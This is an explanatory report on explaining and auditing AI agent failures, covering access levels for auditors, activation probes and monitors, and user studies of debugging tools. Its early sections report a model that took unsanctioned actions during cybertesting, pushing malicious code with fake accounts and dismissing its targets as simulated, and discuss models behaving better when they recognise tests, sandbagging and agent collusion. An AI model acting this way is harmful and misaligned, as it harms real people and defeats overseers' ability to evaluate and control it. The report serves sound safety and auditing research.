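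AISI also had an incident that summer, but in its case the internet connection was deliberate. AISI's *Incident Report* explains that the institute tests models under permissive conditions to find out what they can do. Its security team noticed unusual data transfers on 28 July. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in 9 of 43 runs. In the most serious run, it submitted malicious code to a software project and used fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it. No real-world harm resulted, according to AISI (2026).

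AISI and Anthropic investigated separately and published their findings on the same day in October. AISI had designed the test, so it could build simulated copies and run the model again in them. Its researchers studied the model's actions and writing in these copies and asked it about the limits of its task. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) report in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* that the model often called the people it was targeting simulated and gave invalid reasons for this. It also often attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people.

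This agrees with Anthropic's September finding about a different Mythos 5 incident. The agreement is valuable because AISI used its own test rather than relying on Anthropic's reading of the activations. Järviniemi and colleagues found similar behaviour in models from other developers, though it was most pronounced in Mythos 5, so something peculiar to Anthropic's training is unlikely to be the whole explanation. They advise evaluators to treat harmful behaviour in a simulation as important evidence even if the model writes that nothing in it is real.

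### Why newer models behaved better

Both organisations found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model they tested. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), the two organisations disagree about why newer models did better. One explanation is better training, which Anthropic had already favoured in September. The other is that newer models recognise when someone is evaluating them.

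The dispute is hard to settle because recognising a test can affect behaviour in two ways. A model may behave well because it expects a grade, or it may behave badly because it thinks nobody can get hurt. If $q$ is the share of runs in which a model concludes that its surroundings are simulated, then

$$P(\text{harm})=q\,h_{\text{simulated}}+(1-q)\,h_{\text{real}}$$

where each $h$ is the rate of harmful actions given that conclusion. In Anthropic's simulated hacking exercise, Mythos 5 took severely harmful actions in 82 per cent of runs, Mythos 5.1 in 33 per cent and Claude Opus 5 in 31 per cent. The two newer models did so only after writing that their surroundings were simulated, so for them the second term was zero. They drew this conclusion less often than Mythos 5, and were less likely to cause harm when they did. To take invented figures, $q$ might have fallen from 0.95 to 0.60 and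 $h_{\text{simulated}}$ from 0.86 to 0.55.

This looks like an effect of training, but the calculation relies on what the models wrote. A newer model could behave well because it recognised the test, without mentioning it, and so look safer in tests than it is. A more direct experiment would be to weaken the model's internal representation of being tested, as Anthropic did with Claude Sonnet 4.5, and check whether harmful actions become more common.

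Anthropic also had the newer models continue from decisive moments in the original transcripts, which contain responses from real systems. Mythos 5.1 declined to go ahead in roughly 75 to 85 per cent of replays at each of three such moments. Opus 5 always declined at one, about half the time at another and almost never at the third. Each replay lasted only one turn and began with another model's actions, so the results are a limited guide to what either model would do in its own run.

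How much the newer models improved depends on the exercise and on which older models they are compared with. In the hacking exercise, they caused severe harm less often than Mythos 5 but more often than the older Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, which did so in 21 and 22 per cent of runs. In a second exercise, which tempted models to leave a restricted environment, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did better than every older model, with rates of 15 and 0 per cent. The training experiment gives Anthropic's explanation some support, but none of these results measures how much it mattered that models recognised they were being tested.

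### Few cases, held mostly by the developers

All these explanations rest on a few events, none of which was designed as an experiment. Nine of 43 runs is 21 per cent, but with so few runs the true rate for the same test could plausibly be anywhere from 11 to 35 per cent. The seven runs behind Anthropic's four incidents are also not independent, because in four of them Opus 4.7 was attempting the same exercise and mistook the same real company for its target.

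The incidents also had no control group. Replays can provide one afterwards, but they start from a transcript in which the model has often already done harm, and a simulated tool result may differ from what a real system would have returned. AISI's other 34 runs with Mythos 5 are a more natural comparison, because the model and the test were the same. But the runs may have diverged by chance long before the first unsanctioned action, and an investigator would have to find where.

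Real incidents reveal behaviour that tests failed to predict. Anthropic's checks before release had not revealed misalignment this severe. The company had never tried a hacking exercise that had no solution within its permitted scope and mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality. No benchmark with planted behaviour would have revealed that gap in its testing.

Outsiders can check these explanations only as far as the developer allows. Wijk and colleagues had to ask OpenAI for each new set of data, and they did not see OpenAI's own report before it came out. Anthropic has agreed to broader terms for METR's investigation of its four incidents. The investigation will last at least eight weeks, METR can read transcripts from outside the incident period, and employees may share confidential information with it. Anthropic has also published the full Mythos 5 transcript, so anyone can dispute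 its interpretation of what the model wrote. Checking the readings of the model's activations would require the weights, which Anthropic has kept.

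## What open weights make possible

Anyone can read the activations of an open-weight model, whereas only Anthropic can read those of Mythos 5. Many other methods require less access than the weights give, but more than a commercial interface usually provides.

### What each family of methods needs

| Methods | Least access needed | Through a closed commercial interface |
|---|---|---|
| Asking for reasons, hint tests on stated reasons | Text in and out | Yes |
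| Leave-one-out, LIME, SHAP, ContextCite | The probability of a given answer | By sampling and counting answers if the provider hides probabilities |
| Resampling or editing a chain of thought | The full chain and a model that will continue it | No, if the provider returns only a summary |
| Replaying a team's run | The full trace, saved tool states and the same models | Yes, until the provider changes a model |
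| Gradients, integrated gradients, relevance propagation | Weights | No |
| Probes, lenses, sparse autoencoders, natural language autoencoders | Activations | No |
| Patching and steering | Activations that the investigator can change | No |
| Fine-tuning to bring out hidden abilities | A way to train the model | Only if the provider offers fine-tuning |
| Tracing an output to its training text | Training data | No |

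Sampling can replace token probabilities, but small effects then take a lot of runs to detect. To have an 80 per cent chance of telling two probabilities $p_1$ and $p_2$ apart, with a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm, an investigator needs roughly

$$n\approx\frac{7.8\,[\,p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\,]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

answers to each version of the prompt. If removing one sentence lowers the probability of "Berlin" from 0.90 to 0.88, that means about 3,800 answers to each version. With token probabilities, one run of each would do. A fall from 0.90 to 0.20 would show up within about ten answers. Models that reason first need repeated sampling in any case, because the probability of the answer depends on the reasoning that came before it.

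### What commercial interfaces return

*Thinking*, a page in Anthropic's developer documentation, stated in November 2026 that no setting returns Claude's raw chain of thought. Customers can get a summary written by a different model, but on newer models they have to ask for it because the field is empty by default. Each block of reasoning also comes with an encrypted copy, which the customer sends back unchanged so the model can continue from it. On several models, asking for the internal reasoning in the reply itself may lead to a refusal.

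OpenAI's *Reasoning models* describes a similar arrangement for GPT-5.5, with optional summaries, encrypted reasoning and a count of the reasoning tokens. Google's *Gemini thinking* also describes an encrypted signature and an optional summary. These encrypted blocks are the closest the three interfaces come to exposing an internal signal, and customers can't read them. Some customers may be able to negotiate more access. In January 2026, AWS's *Extended thinking* guide told customers who use Claude through Amazon to contact their account team for the full reasoning of Claude 4 models.

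Token probabilities have also become harder to get. In August 2025, Microsoft, which resells OpenAI's models, listed token probabilities as unsupported for reasoning models. Chlenski and colleagues could test only some closed models because others did not provide these probabilities.

A summary adds a second place where an explanation can go wrong. Suppose a model mentions a hint in 40 per cent of its chains and the summariser keeps 70 per cent of those mentions. A hint test on the summaries would find the hint in 28 per cent of them, and the investigator couldn't tell whether the model or the summariser had left it out of the others.

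### The Berlin team with mixed access

Suppose the researcher in the Berlin run is an open-weight model that the team's owner runs on its own computers, while the planner and the checker are closed models accessed through commercial interfaces. The owner saved the full trace but no activations.

The owner can still recover the researcher's activations. *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second* (2026) did this in a study of whether a probe can predict that an agent is about to reveal a secret. It re-ran every saved prompt through the model's open weights, and the new replies closely matched the originals. The owner can also feed in the original report and read the activations at each token, so the model doesn't need to write the same report again. But the saved text has to be complete, including the hidden markers that separate messages, and the weights have to be the same version.

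| Question | Researcher (open weights) | Planner and checker (closed) |
|---|---|---|
| Which part of the input mattered? | Remove parts and read the probabilities, or use gradients | Remove parts and count the answers |
| Was "Bonn" present internally? | Try a lens or a probe, then test it with patching | The owner can only ask the model, which tests what it knows and not what it used |
| Did the written reasoning lead to the action? | Resample or edit the full chain | The owner has at most a summary |
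| Would a different message have changed the action? | Replay the step | Replay the step |

The owner can also replay the whole team's run without access to any model's weights. They can correct the researcher's report or the approval at step 6, then count how often the team gives the right answer.

The owner can't explain the internal computation for the whole run. An attribution graph could trace the path from the page on today's parliament to the word "Berlin" in the researcher's report. The owner can then measure how the planner responds to the word, but can't trace how it arrives at that response. A search for collusion would be even more limited. If the owner suspected that the researcher and the checker had colluded, it could probe only the researcher. It could replace the checker with an open-weight model and run the team again, but it would then be studying a different team.

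### The argument that black-box access is not enough

The owner wants to explain one wrong answer, but an auditor has to judge what a model might do in untested cases, usually with less access to it. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) made the first full case that auditors' access is too narrow.

They argue mainly that an auditor can try only a tiny share of the possible inputs, so testing can prove that a problem exists but not that there is none. The result also depends on which inputs the auditor thinks of. A developer that knows the tests can train the model to pass them without fixing the fault. From outside, the auditor can't separate the model from the filters around it, so a refusal may come from either. When the auditor does find a problem, the outputs give few clues about how to fix it.

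White-box access allows stronger searches, because gradients show which changes to an input will bring the model closer to failing. Casper and colleagues note that several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 came from running such a search on an open model and reusing the resulting text. They also argue for "outside-the-box" access to training data, documentation and the developer's own test results.

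Their example of what activations could add is a test of whether a model flatters users by adapting its answers to their politics. Chatting with the model can only produce examples of its behavior. If no classifier could tell from the activations whether the user had said they were liberal or conservative, that would be stronger evidence that the model doesn't adapt. The reasoning is sound, but the test would be hard to pass. A capable model almost certainly represents what a user has just said, whether or not it flatters them, and a classifier's failure to find that information wouldn't prove it was absent.

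They also think explanations based on changing the input are often misleading. This is true of many attribution scores, but white-box access doesn't remove the problem. Bilodeau and colleagues' impossibility theorem applies to both integrated gradients, which needs the weights, and SHAP, which doesn't.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) defends black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit. It argues that auditors can query an AI system as often as they like, and that the results show how the system would behave in use. The same test works on models of any design and carries less risk of leaking trade secrets. The paper accepts that some audits need more access and asks which ones. Google had gone further in 2021, telling European lawmakers that there would always be better ways to verify a system's performance than access to its source code. Casper and colleagues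 quote this claim and call it unsubstantiated.

Evidence since 2024 supports the general claim better than it supports tools that read activations, which added little in Pando and AuditBench. AuditBench classes its best tools as black-box, but they still require more than a chat window. One has the model continue raw text with no chat format, and another has it write the user's next message. Anyone who runs an open model can do both, while a commercial provider can block them. On the models hardest to audit, no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

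Other kinds of access have made a clearer difference. Fine-tuning exposed a sandbagging model that the British team had missed, and searching the training documents uncovered the planted motive in Anthropic's test. Methods for finding the faulty step in an agent team do much worse when the trace lacks inputs. Access to activations could matter more if models write down less of their reasoning, which is one reason Lindsey gives for developing white-box monitors now.

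### Open models as stand-ins for closed ones

Researchers who lack a closed model's weights might study an open model instead and assume that the two work in much the same way. *RoPE-LIME* (Picov and Goru, 2026) does this for attribution. It takes a fixed output from a closed model, removes parts of the prompt and measures how the output's probability changes in a smaller open model. This saves many calls to the closed model and avoids comparing newly generated texts. But the scores describe what made the output likely for the small model rather than for the closed one.

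*Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) builds a separate surrogate to approximate each model it explains. It tests the approach on GPT-4o mini and on two open-weight models that it treats as closed. With the open-weight models, researchers can compare the surrogate's scores with scores from white-box methods.

Without a specially trained surrogate, such scores carry over less well. The leave-one-out results of Chlenski and colleagues correspond to a typical correlation between models of about 0.67, which is high enough to shortlist sentences but too low to determine which one mattered most. An investigator could use an open model to pick the five likeliest sentences out of 100, then remove those five from the closed model's prompt and count its answers.

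Findings about activations can transfer much better, but under a condition that rules out most closed models. Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Is Not Model-Specific*, moved three tools between 110 pairs of models with 1 to 72 billion weights. One was a direction that makes a model refuse requests, and the other two read off whether an answer is correct and whether a text is positive. Their method runs the same prompts through both models and fits a linear map $M$ from one set of activations to the other:

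$$h_{\text{target}}\approx M\,h_{\text{source}}$$

A direction $v$ in the source model then becomes $Mv$ in the target.

When Armstrong and colleagues fitted the map on ordinary questions, the transferred refusal direction had 54 per cent of the effect of the target's own direction. Adding unlabelled prompts of the kind the tool deals with raised this to 102 per cent. For the correctness direction, recovery rose from 16–77 per cent to 88–98 per cent. Control directions recovered at most 1 per cent.

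The extra prompts matter because a map can be right only about differences it has seen. Suppose the activations are centred on zero and none of the fitting prompts varies along a direction $u$, so that $u\cdot h=0$ for all of them. For any list of numbers $w$,

$$(M+wu^{\top})h=Mh+w(u\cdot h)=Mh$$

so infinitely many maps fit the prompts equally well and disagree about where to send $u$. If the prompts include no requests that a model would refuse, the refusal direction may be close to such a $u$. Armstrong and colleagues turned this idea into a coverage score that needs no labels, and it tracked how well a tool transferred in more than 16,000 runs.

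Fitting the map requires activations from both models. So a company could move a probe from an open model into its own closed one, but the owner of the Berlin team couldn't move one into the checker.

Without a map, the choice of models matters. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) found that a transferred probe's success depended more on the particular pair of models than on whether they had the same family or size. A shared origin seems to help more than a shared family name. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) compared two versions of OLMo 3 trained from the same base model. Directions for ten traits carried over from one version to the other, but not between families. In one comparison, a version's directions reduced prediction error by 61.3 per cent on its own text and by 57.3 per cent on the other version's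 text.

This gives some support to a proposal in *Position* (2025) that the law should require leading AI companies to release a small "analog" of each closed model. Researchers would develop tools on the small model, and the company would apply them to the large one. The paper cites experiments in which steering directions from models with 0.5 to 1 billion weights worked in much larger ones, typically performing within 5 to 10 per cent of the larger models' own directions. Armstrong and colleagues compared only open models, and only the developers of the largest closed models can test whether the results hold for those models.

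An open model standing in for a closed one must also be capable of the behaviour being studied. The best open-weight models are some months behind the best closed ones, so they may lack behaviours that have only just appeared in closed models.

Open models do have ready-made tools. A logit lens requires only the weights. Google's Gemma Scope is a set of trained sparse autoencoders for its Gemma models, and Goodfire has released autoencoders for two Llama models. Sheshadri and colleagues have published their 56 altered models and their investigator. The National Deep Inference Fabric, a US research project, hosts large open models so that researchers without the hardware can read and change their activations remotely.

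### Weights without the training data

Weights don't contain a readable copy of the training text. If the researcher's model associates the German parliament with Berlin, the researcher can locate that association in the activations but can't look up which documents it came from. In Casper and colleagues' classification, evaluating the training data is impossible even with full white-box access, because it requires the data itself.

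Only fully open models let the public compare a model's output with its training data. The Allen Institute for AI publishes the training data of its OLMo models along with the weights, and its OLMoTrace tool searches that data for passages that match parts of an output word for word.

A match shows that the model could have learned the phrase there, but not that the passage caused the output. The causal question is how much the output would change if training had left out passage $z$:

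$$I(z)=\log P_{D}(y\mid x)-\log P_{D\setminus z}(y\mid x)$$

Here $D$ is the training data, $x$ is the prompt and $y$ is the output. Measuring the score directly would require retraining the model without $z$, so researchers estimate it. Like leave-one-out, the score understates the influence of repeated information. If thousands of passages place the parliament in Berlin, each gets a score near zero.

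Developers can make much better use of their own training data than outsiders can. Anthropic found the training examples that led Claude Opus 4.6 to answer English prompts in other languages because it could search for them. If the owner of the Berlin team used Llama, Gemma or another model whose developer keeps the training data private, they could record every activation and still be unable to search for the examples behind a behavior.

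### A bank that reads its agents' activations

Open weights let a company monitor its agents internally without the developer's help. Tatsat and Shater tried this at Barclays (*Beyond the Black Box*, 2026). In October, Mannix described it as a research setup (*Barclays built a system to spot AI agents that might go rogue*, 2026).

Just before an agent acts, the system reads the activations of an open-weight model, either GPT-OSS 20B or Gemma 3 27B. It averages them over the last 32 tokens and uses publicly available sparse autoencoders to convert them into features. One probe on these features estimates whether the next step needs a tool, such as a search for market data. Another estimates whether the tool call is low, medium or high risk. The bank could then let the action go ahead, send it for review or block it.

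The first probe was right in 75.3 per cent of test steps for GPT-OSS and 71.4 per cent for Gemma. It is most useful for catching missed tool calls. In a replay of 760 tasks, GPT-OSS failed to call a tool in 343 of the steps that needed one (34.2 per cent), and the probe flagged about 258 of them. But it also raised a false alarm in 23 per cent of the test steps that needed no tool. If that rate holds for the steps where the agent made no call, the probe would raise about 200 false alarms in addition to the 258 correct ones.

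The risk probe was 90.3 per cent accurate for GPT-OSS, but always answering "low" would have been 88.8 per cent accurate, because 876 of the 987 tool calls in the test were low risk. It is more informative that the probe recognised 49 of the 69 high-risk calls.

It isn't clear how much of this depends on activations. The first probe learned from labels for what each step required. Among steps that needed a tool, it flagged about the same share whether or not the agent went on to call one. It may therefore mostly detect the kind of request the agent received, which is also visible in the text. *Pre-Crime for Agents* includes a comparison that would help settle this, a word-count classifier trained on the same cases as the probe.

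Tatsat and Shater report that probes on the raw activations were more accurate than probes on autoencoder features in the main test, but they keep the features because a reviewer can inspect them after an alarm. For risk in Gemma, the top features concern passwords and logins, which makes sense, although the labels already counted authentication as high risk. For tool use in GPT-OSS, the top features include "mathematical expressions, numbers" and "legal and formal language", which would help a reviewer very little. Switching off the top ten features reversed the probe's decision in 4 of 10 cases. Tatsat and Shater point out that this shows what the monitor relies on, not what made the agent act.

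### Evaluators on site and secure remote access

Running the same monitor on a closed model would require the developer's cooperation. Casper and colleagues describe two ways a developer can give outsiders white-box access while keeping the weights on its premises.

With secure remote access, the auditor sends a program to the developer's servers and gets only the results back. Some results would give away the weights. If $H$ is a square table of independent activations and an auditor can obtain both $H$ and the product $WH$ for one layer, then

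$$W=(WH)H^{-1}$$

recovers that layer exactly. The developer therefore has to be able to refuse some requests, and Casper and colleagues suggest that someone should rule on disputes. In one variant, auditors build their tests on a mock model and mock data, then submit them to run on the real ones. Even token probabilities can reveal details of a model's architecture, according to *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, which gives providers a reason to hide them.

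Evaluators can work more freely on site, under confidentiality agreements like those that bind employees. Casper and colleagues compare this to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which has more than 300 inspectors who visit nuclear facilities. But being on site doesn't guarantee full access. METR's investigators spent six days at OpenAI and couldn't run the model behind most of the agents.

Outside evaluators often have little time as well. Under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations, but outside evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about a week. *Expanding External Access*, which Casper co-wrote, suggests white-box access for models whose abilities have increased sharply or whose release depends on the evaluation's result. *Frontier AI Auditing* reports that developers still decide what access outsiders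 get.

Researchers can study an open-weight model without an access agreement. Anyone can repeat an analysis on the same weights years later, which is rarely possible when access was through a visit or a temporary remote account. Access to a closed model, however, lets researchers study the system that people are using, including its filters and perhaps its training records.

A customer who wants to explain one wrong answer is unlikely to get either kind of access to a closed model. The owner of the Berlin team could instead use an open-weight model for the checker, whose silent mistakes are the hardest to explain from a trace. The owner would have to test whether the open model catches as many errors as the closed one, because a checker that is easier to explain but misses more errors could leave users worse off.

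## Surveys of the literature and studies with users

The owner of the Berlin team could have a correct explanation of the failure and still not know what to fix. A convincing explanation might only make a user more confident in a wrong answer. Researchers have studied how well explanations serve such people by counting what published papers report and by watching people use explanation tools.

### What counting papers shows

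*Multi-Agent Explainability Needs Contracts Before Methods*, a position paper at the machine-learning conference ICML 2026, analysed 2,381 papers on multi-agent systems published in leading venues between 2021 and 2025. It reports that 65 per cent did not specify whom explanations were for, 76 per cent gave no quantitative bounds for evaluation, and 99 per cent ignored auditability, or whether someone else can check an explanation later.

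The paper proposes that researchers write two "contracts" before developing a method. The research contract states what a study will explain and how to judge the result. The agent contract states how each agent should behave, so that researchers explaining a failure have a standard to measure it against. The table lists the elements of both, with invented entries for the Berlin team.

| Contract | Element | Entry for the Berlin team |
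|---|---|---|
| Research | What to explain | Why the team answered "Berlin" |
| Research | Stakeholder | The team's owner |
| Research | Intervention unit | One agent's message |
| Research | Evaluation bounds | The proposed repair works in at least 15 of 20 replays |
| Research | Adversarial context | Web pages may contain planted instructions |
| Research | Auditability | The owner keeps the full trace for a year |
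| Agent (checker) | Obligations | Compare every claim with a source |
| Agent (checker) | Permissions | Run its own web search |
| Agent (checker) | Prohibitions | Approve a claim that has no source |
| Agent (checker) | Violation criteria | An approval with no source in the trace |
| Agent (checker) | Accountability chain | The checker for the approval, the owner for the checker's instructions |

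The count shows that the omissions are common, but not that they cause the problems the paper attributes to them, such as results that nobody can compare or reproduce. Testing this would require comparing studies that specify these things with studies that don't, or asking a randomly chosen half of a group of researchers to write contracts first. The percentages also describe papers on multi-agent systems in general, and some of these, such as a paper that trains warehouse robots to avoid collisions, may have no reason to name an audience for explanations. The figures could be quite different for papers that set out to explain something.

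The experiments on failed runs support the agent contract better. Who&When and TraceElephant would identify different steps of the Berlin run as decisive, because only TraceElephant's rule depends on what the checker's job was. A written obligation would settle whether the checker had failed at that job.

In a second position paper at the same conference, *Explainability Research Must Prioritize Foundations over Ad-hoc Methods*, Moshkovitz, Srinivas, Semenova and colleagues (2026) looked only at papers about explainability. They examined 617 from three leading machine-learning conferences in 2023 and 2024. Of these, 77 per cent proposed a new method, 56 per cent claimed to test faithfulness and 11 per cent included a study with users. They left out conferences on human-computer interaction, where user studies are more common.

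A language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, read the papers and answered 20 yes-or-no questions about each one. Moshkovitz and colleagues checked 25 of its answers and agreed with 88 per cent of them. With such a small sample, the true rate of agreement could plausibly be anywhere from 70 to 96 per cent. If the model gives the wrong answer with probability $e$, whichever answer is correct, then the share it reports, $q$, depends on the true share $p$:

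$$q=p(1-e)+(1-p)e$$

With $e=0.12$, a reported 77 per cent means that about 86 per cent of the papers proposed a new method. But the model would label about 12 per cent of papers as having user studies even if none had one. The reported 11 per cent is therefore hard to interpret unless the model was more accurate on that question, and 25 checks spread over 20 questions are too few to tell whether it was.

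### How people choose a method

Moshkovitz and colleagues also surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners who had used explanation methods. Respondents could give more than one reason for choosing a method. About 53 per cent had chosen one because it was easy to implement or well documented, 47 per cent because it was popular, and 29 per cent because rigorous research supported it. Roughly three quarters found the explanations moderately or significantly helpful, but 44 per cent didn't know how to check their quality. Almost a quarter had not tested whether the explanations were faithful, or had assumed that they were.

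They conclude that the field should work out what explanations are for before producing more methods. One could object that deep learning also had working methods long before it had a theory. They answer that its predictions were measurably improving, while explainability has no clear signal of progress. This is a fair description of much of the field, but benchmarks such as Pando do provide a signal.

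*Virgil* (Ciaperoni, Kutluk and colleagues, 2026) is a searchable guide for choosing among 43 tools that explain language models. Users can filter the tools by task, model type and whether they need white-box access. Each tool has a card that lists its strengths and limitations, and Virgil can run some of the tools and show their results side by side. Of ten researchers who gave feedback, eight found it intuitive and nine said they would probably recommend it. The cards sort tools by whether they explain text classification or text generation, so users can't filter for methods that explain a whole run of a multi-agent system.

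Virgil's example also shows how easily a user can accept an explanation without checking whether it is correct. A user wants to know which words made a model classify "The movie was good" as positive. The first gradient method gives unstable scores on similar inputs, so the user switches to integrated gradients, which is more stable and highlights "good" more clearly. Stability and clarity are reasons to prefer the second result, but they don't show that it is correct, because a method can give the same wrong answer every time and "good" is the word most people would expect. Removing "good" and running the model again would be a more direct test.

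### Five questions about an agent team

*Transparency in Agentic AI* (Raza, Radwan and colleagues, 2026), from the Vector Institute, a Canadian research centre, reviews work from 2017 to 2025 and sorts methods for agents by five questions. The table gives the paper's categories in plain words and one possible set of answers for the Berlin run.

| Question | Categories in the survey | In the Berlin run |
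|---|---|---|
| What should be visible? | Goals, beliefs, plans, memory, tool inputs and outputs, policies, outcomes | The search query and the two pages it returned |
| Why? | Faithfulness, usefulness, compliance, robustness, equity, auditability | Usefulness, because the owner wants to repair the team |
| How? | Records built into the agent, explanations produced afterwards, study of the model's internals, logs and replay, dialogue with people | Logs and replay |
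| When? | Before deployment, during the run, after the outcome | After the outcome |
| For whom? | End users, developers, auditors, regulators, other affected people | The owner, as the team's developer |

The answer to the last question usually affects the answers to the others. An auditor would want signed records and a way to repeat the run, while the person who asked about 1980 would want a sentence or two in plain language and a way to challenge the answer.

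The questions can help an owner notice what a method leaves out, but they don't show which method is right. One of the survey's tables lists attention weights and relevance propagation in the same row, although attention is much weaker evidence of what influenced an output. Raza and colleagues find the largest gaps in explanations of tool use, memory and coordination between agents. They ran no experiments or user studies.

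### A packet for the Berlin run

Raza and colleagues also propose a standard record for each decision, the Minimal Explanation Packet. It contains a summary of the plan, references to the evidence, the tool calls, any policies or fairness warnings that the run triggered, signatures with timestamps, and an estimate of the resources used. An earlier version by Chaduvula and colleagues, from the same group, has a separate part for verification. The table combines the two versions for the Berlin run, with invented details.

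| Part | Entry |
|---|---|
| Plan summary | Find the city, draft an answer, have it checked. Rejected alternative: answer from memory |
| Evidence references | Page on today's parliament and page on its history, each with a hash |
| Tool calls | One web search for "German parliament seat", two pages returned, no errors |
| Policies and fairness | No guardrail triggered, no disparity found |
| Signatures and timestamps | Signed by the agent software and the owner, 14:02:10 to 14:02:41 |
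| Resources | Seven steps, energy use not measured |
| Verification | The report conflicts with the history page. Without the page on today's parliament, the researcher wrote "Bonn" in 18 of 20 replays |

A hash is a short code computed from a file, and the code changes if anyone alters the file. The hashes would let an auditor confirm that the saved pages are the ones the researcher received.

In the survey's design, a program checks each packet before the system releases its answer:

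1. The signatures are valid.
2. The hashes match the recorded traces.
3. The recorded steps agree with the plan at least as closely as a set threshold.
4. Any measured disparity between groups of people is below another threshold.

If a check fails, the program flags the decision, alerts a person and undoes the action. The Berlin packet would pass all four checks because the records are genuine, the team carried out every step of its plan, and the question has nothing to do with groups of people. The checks protect the record from tampering but don't test whether the answer is true. In the table, only the verification row shows a problem, and filling it in required 20 extra runs and a comparison with the sources.

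For a team of agents, Raza and colleagues suggest that each one produce its own packet and that links between the packets show where information came from. An auditor could then follow "Berlin" from the final answer back through the planner's draft to the researcher's report. The links would show that the planner received the word from the researcher, but not whether the planner would have written "Berlin" anyway.

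### What EU law requires

The European Union's AI Act gives some people a legal right to an explanation. According to the text in RGPD's *Article 86*, the right covers decisions based on the output of most of the high-risk systems in the Act's Annex III, which includes uses in employment and education. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation using the system must then explain the system's role in the decision and the decision's main elements. Raza and colleagues note that high-risk systems must also keep logs, allow human oversight and come with information for users. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, gives 2 December 2027 as the start date for the Annex III rules and 2 August 2028 for the rules on high-risk AI in regulated products.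 An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed both. The Annex III rules had been due on 2 August 2026, when most of the Act began to apply. The right to an explanation is in a different chapter from the high-risk requirements, so their postponement doesn't by itself determine when the right applies. Cobalt's *Digital Omnibus on AI* adds that the separate transparency duties in Article 50 have applied since 2 August 2026. A wrong answer about West Germany's parliament would normally give the user no right to an explanation, but a job applicant rejected on the advice of a similar team could have one.

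### Two tools for finding faults in agent teams

Developers usually look for faults by reading logs, which can run to hundreds of messages. For *XAGEN*, Wang, Koh and colleagues (2025) interviewed 12 practitioners at a multinational company about finding faults. One said it was possible to watch each terminal for errors with four servers, but not with 50 agents. Another often couldn't tell whether an agent or the surrounding code was at fault.

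XAGEN, released in December 2025, turns a multi-agent system's log into a flowchart of agents, tasks and tools. A language model judges whether each task's output meets its goal and gives a reason. Users can comment on the outputs, edit the agents' instructions and run the system again.

Eight people from the same organisation tried both XAGEN and a combination of raw logs and AgentOps, a commercial monitoring tool. Each used one system to repair a team of agents that had produced a badly designed web page, and the other to repair a team that wrote the related-work section of an academic paper. Wang and colleagues had set up both teams to fail. They varied the order of the tasks and systems, and gave participants 20 minutes per session. Participants rated XAGEN higher for understanding, usability, helpfulness and satisfaction, and liked its flowchart best.

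These ratings show that people preferred the tool, but they don't measure whether people repaired more faults with it. Wang and colleagues had planted faults in both teams, so they could have checked how many each person found and fixed. They plan to measure time and accuracy. Some participants copied the judge's reasons straight into the agents' instructions, and one called its feedback "sometimes even more thorough than my own". The judge assesses each output against the task and the user's comments but doesn't receive the agent's inputs. In the Berlin run, it could reject the researcher's report only if it had learned the fact in training. It might then reject the planner's draft for the same reason, without showing which error came first.

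*DiLLS* (Sheng, Lin and colleagues, first published February 2026) measured more than users' opinions. Its tool summarises a run at three levels: the overall plans, the actions within each plan and the individual operations in the log. It gets some of this information by asking the agent system questions in ordinary language, such as whether it has made progress.

Sheng and colleagues asked twelve developers of multi-agent systems to each examine two failed runs of Magentic-One, one with DiLLS and one with the same interface showing only a chronological log. The developers had 20 minutes for each run. The study used four failed runs and balanced the pairing of runs and tools across developers. In one run, the system had to find how many more questions about dogs than about owners appeared in a table in a scientific article.

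| Average per participant | Chronological log | DiLLS |
|---|---|---|
| Failures reported | 2.25 | 3.67 |
| Confidence, out of 5 | 3.42 | 4.50 |

Both differences were statistically significant. DiLLS helped most with poor plans and skipped actions, which are hard to notice when reading one message at a time. People using DiLLS also agreed more, with all three who examined a run identifying the same 58 per cent of its failures, compared with 20 per cent for those using the log.

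Sheng and colleagues acknowledge that they had no correct list of failures to compare these reports with. The averages come to 44 reported failures with DiLLS and 27 with the log. If 20 of the 44 and 3 of the 27 were mistaken, both groups would have found 24 real failures. Better agreement doesn't rule out such mistakes, because DiLLS labels plans and actions as failed, and people who see the same labels may make the same mistake. However, participants had to support each failure with evidence from the run, which should have prevented some false reports.

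Replays like DoVer's, which used the same agent team, could partly answer this question by showing how many of the failures that the developers reported affected the outcome.

### More accurate or only more trusting

An explanation is useful to someone checking an AI's answers if it helps them accept the right ones and reject the wrong ones. Let $r$ be the share of answers that are right, $a_R$ the share of right answers that users accept, and $a_W$ the share of wrong answers that they accept. The share of correct decisions is then

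$$\text{accuracy}=r\,a_R+(1-r)(1-a_W)$$

The invented figures below compare a persuasive explanation with an informative one.

| Users see | Accept right answers | Accept wrong answers | Accuracy if half the answers are right | Accuracy if 90% are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 70% | 40% | 65% | 69% |
| Persuasive explanation | 90% | 60% | 65% | 85% |
| Informative explanation | 80% | 20% | 80% | 80% |

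The persuasive explanation makes users accept more right answers and more wrong ones. This does not improve their accuracy when half the answers are right, but it produces the highest accuracy in the table when 90 per cent are right, even though users still accept more wrong answers than without an explanation. A study that reports only overall accuracy could therefore favour an explanation that makes errors harder to catch, so studies should report $a_R$ and $a_W$ separately.

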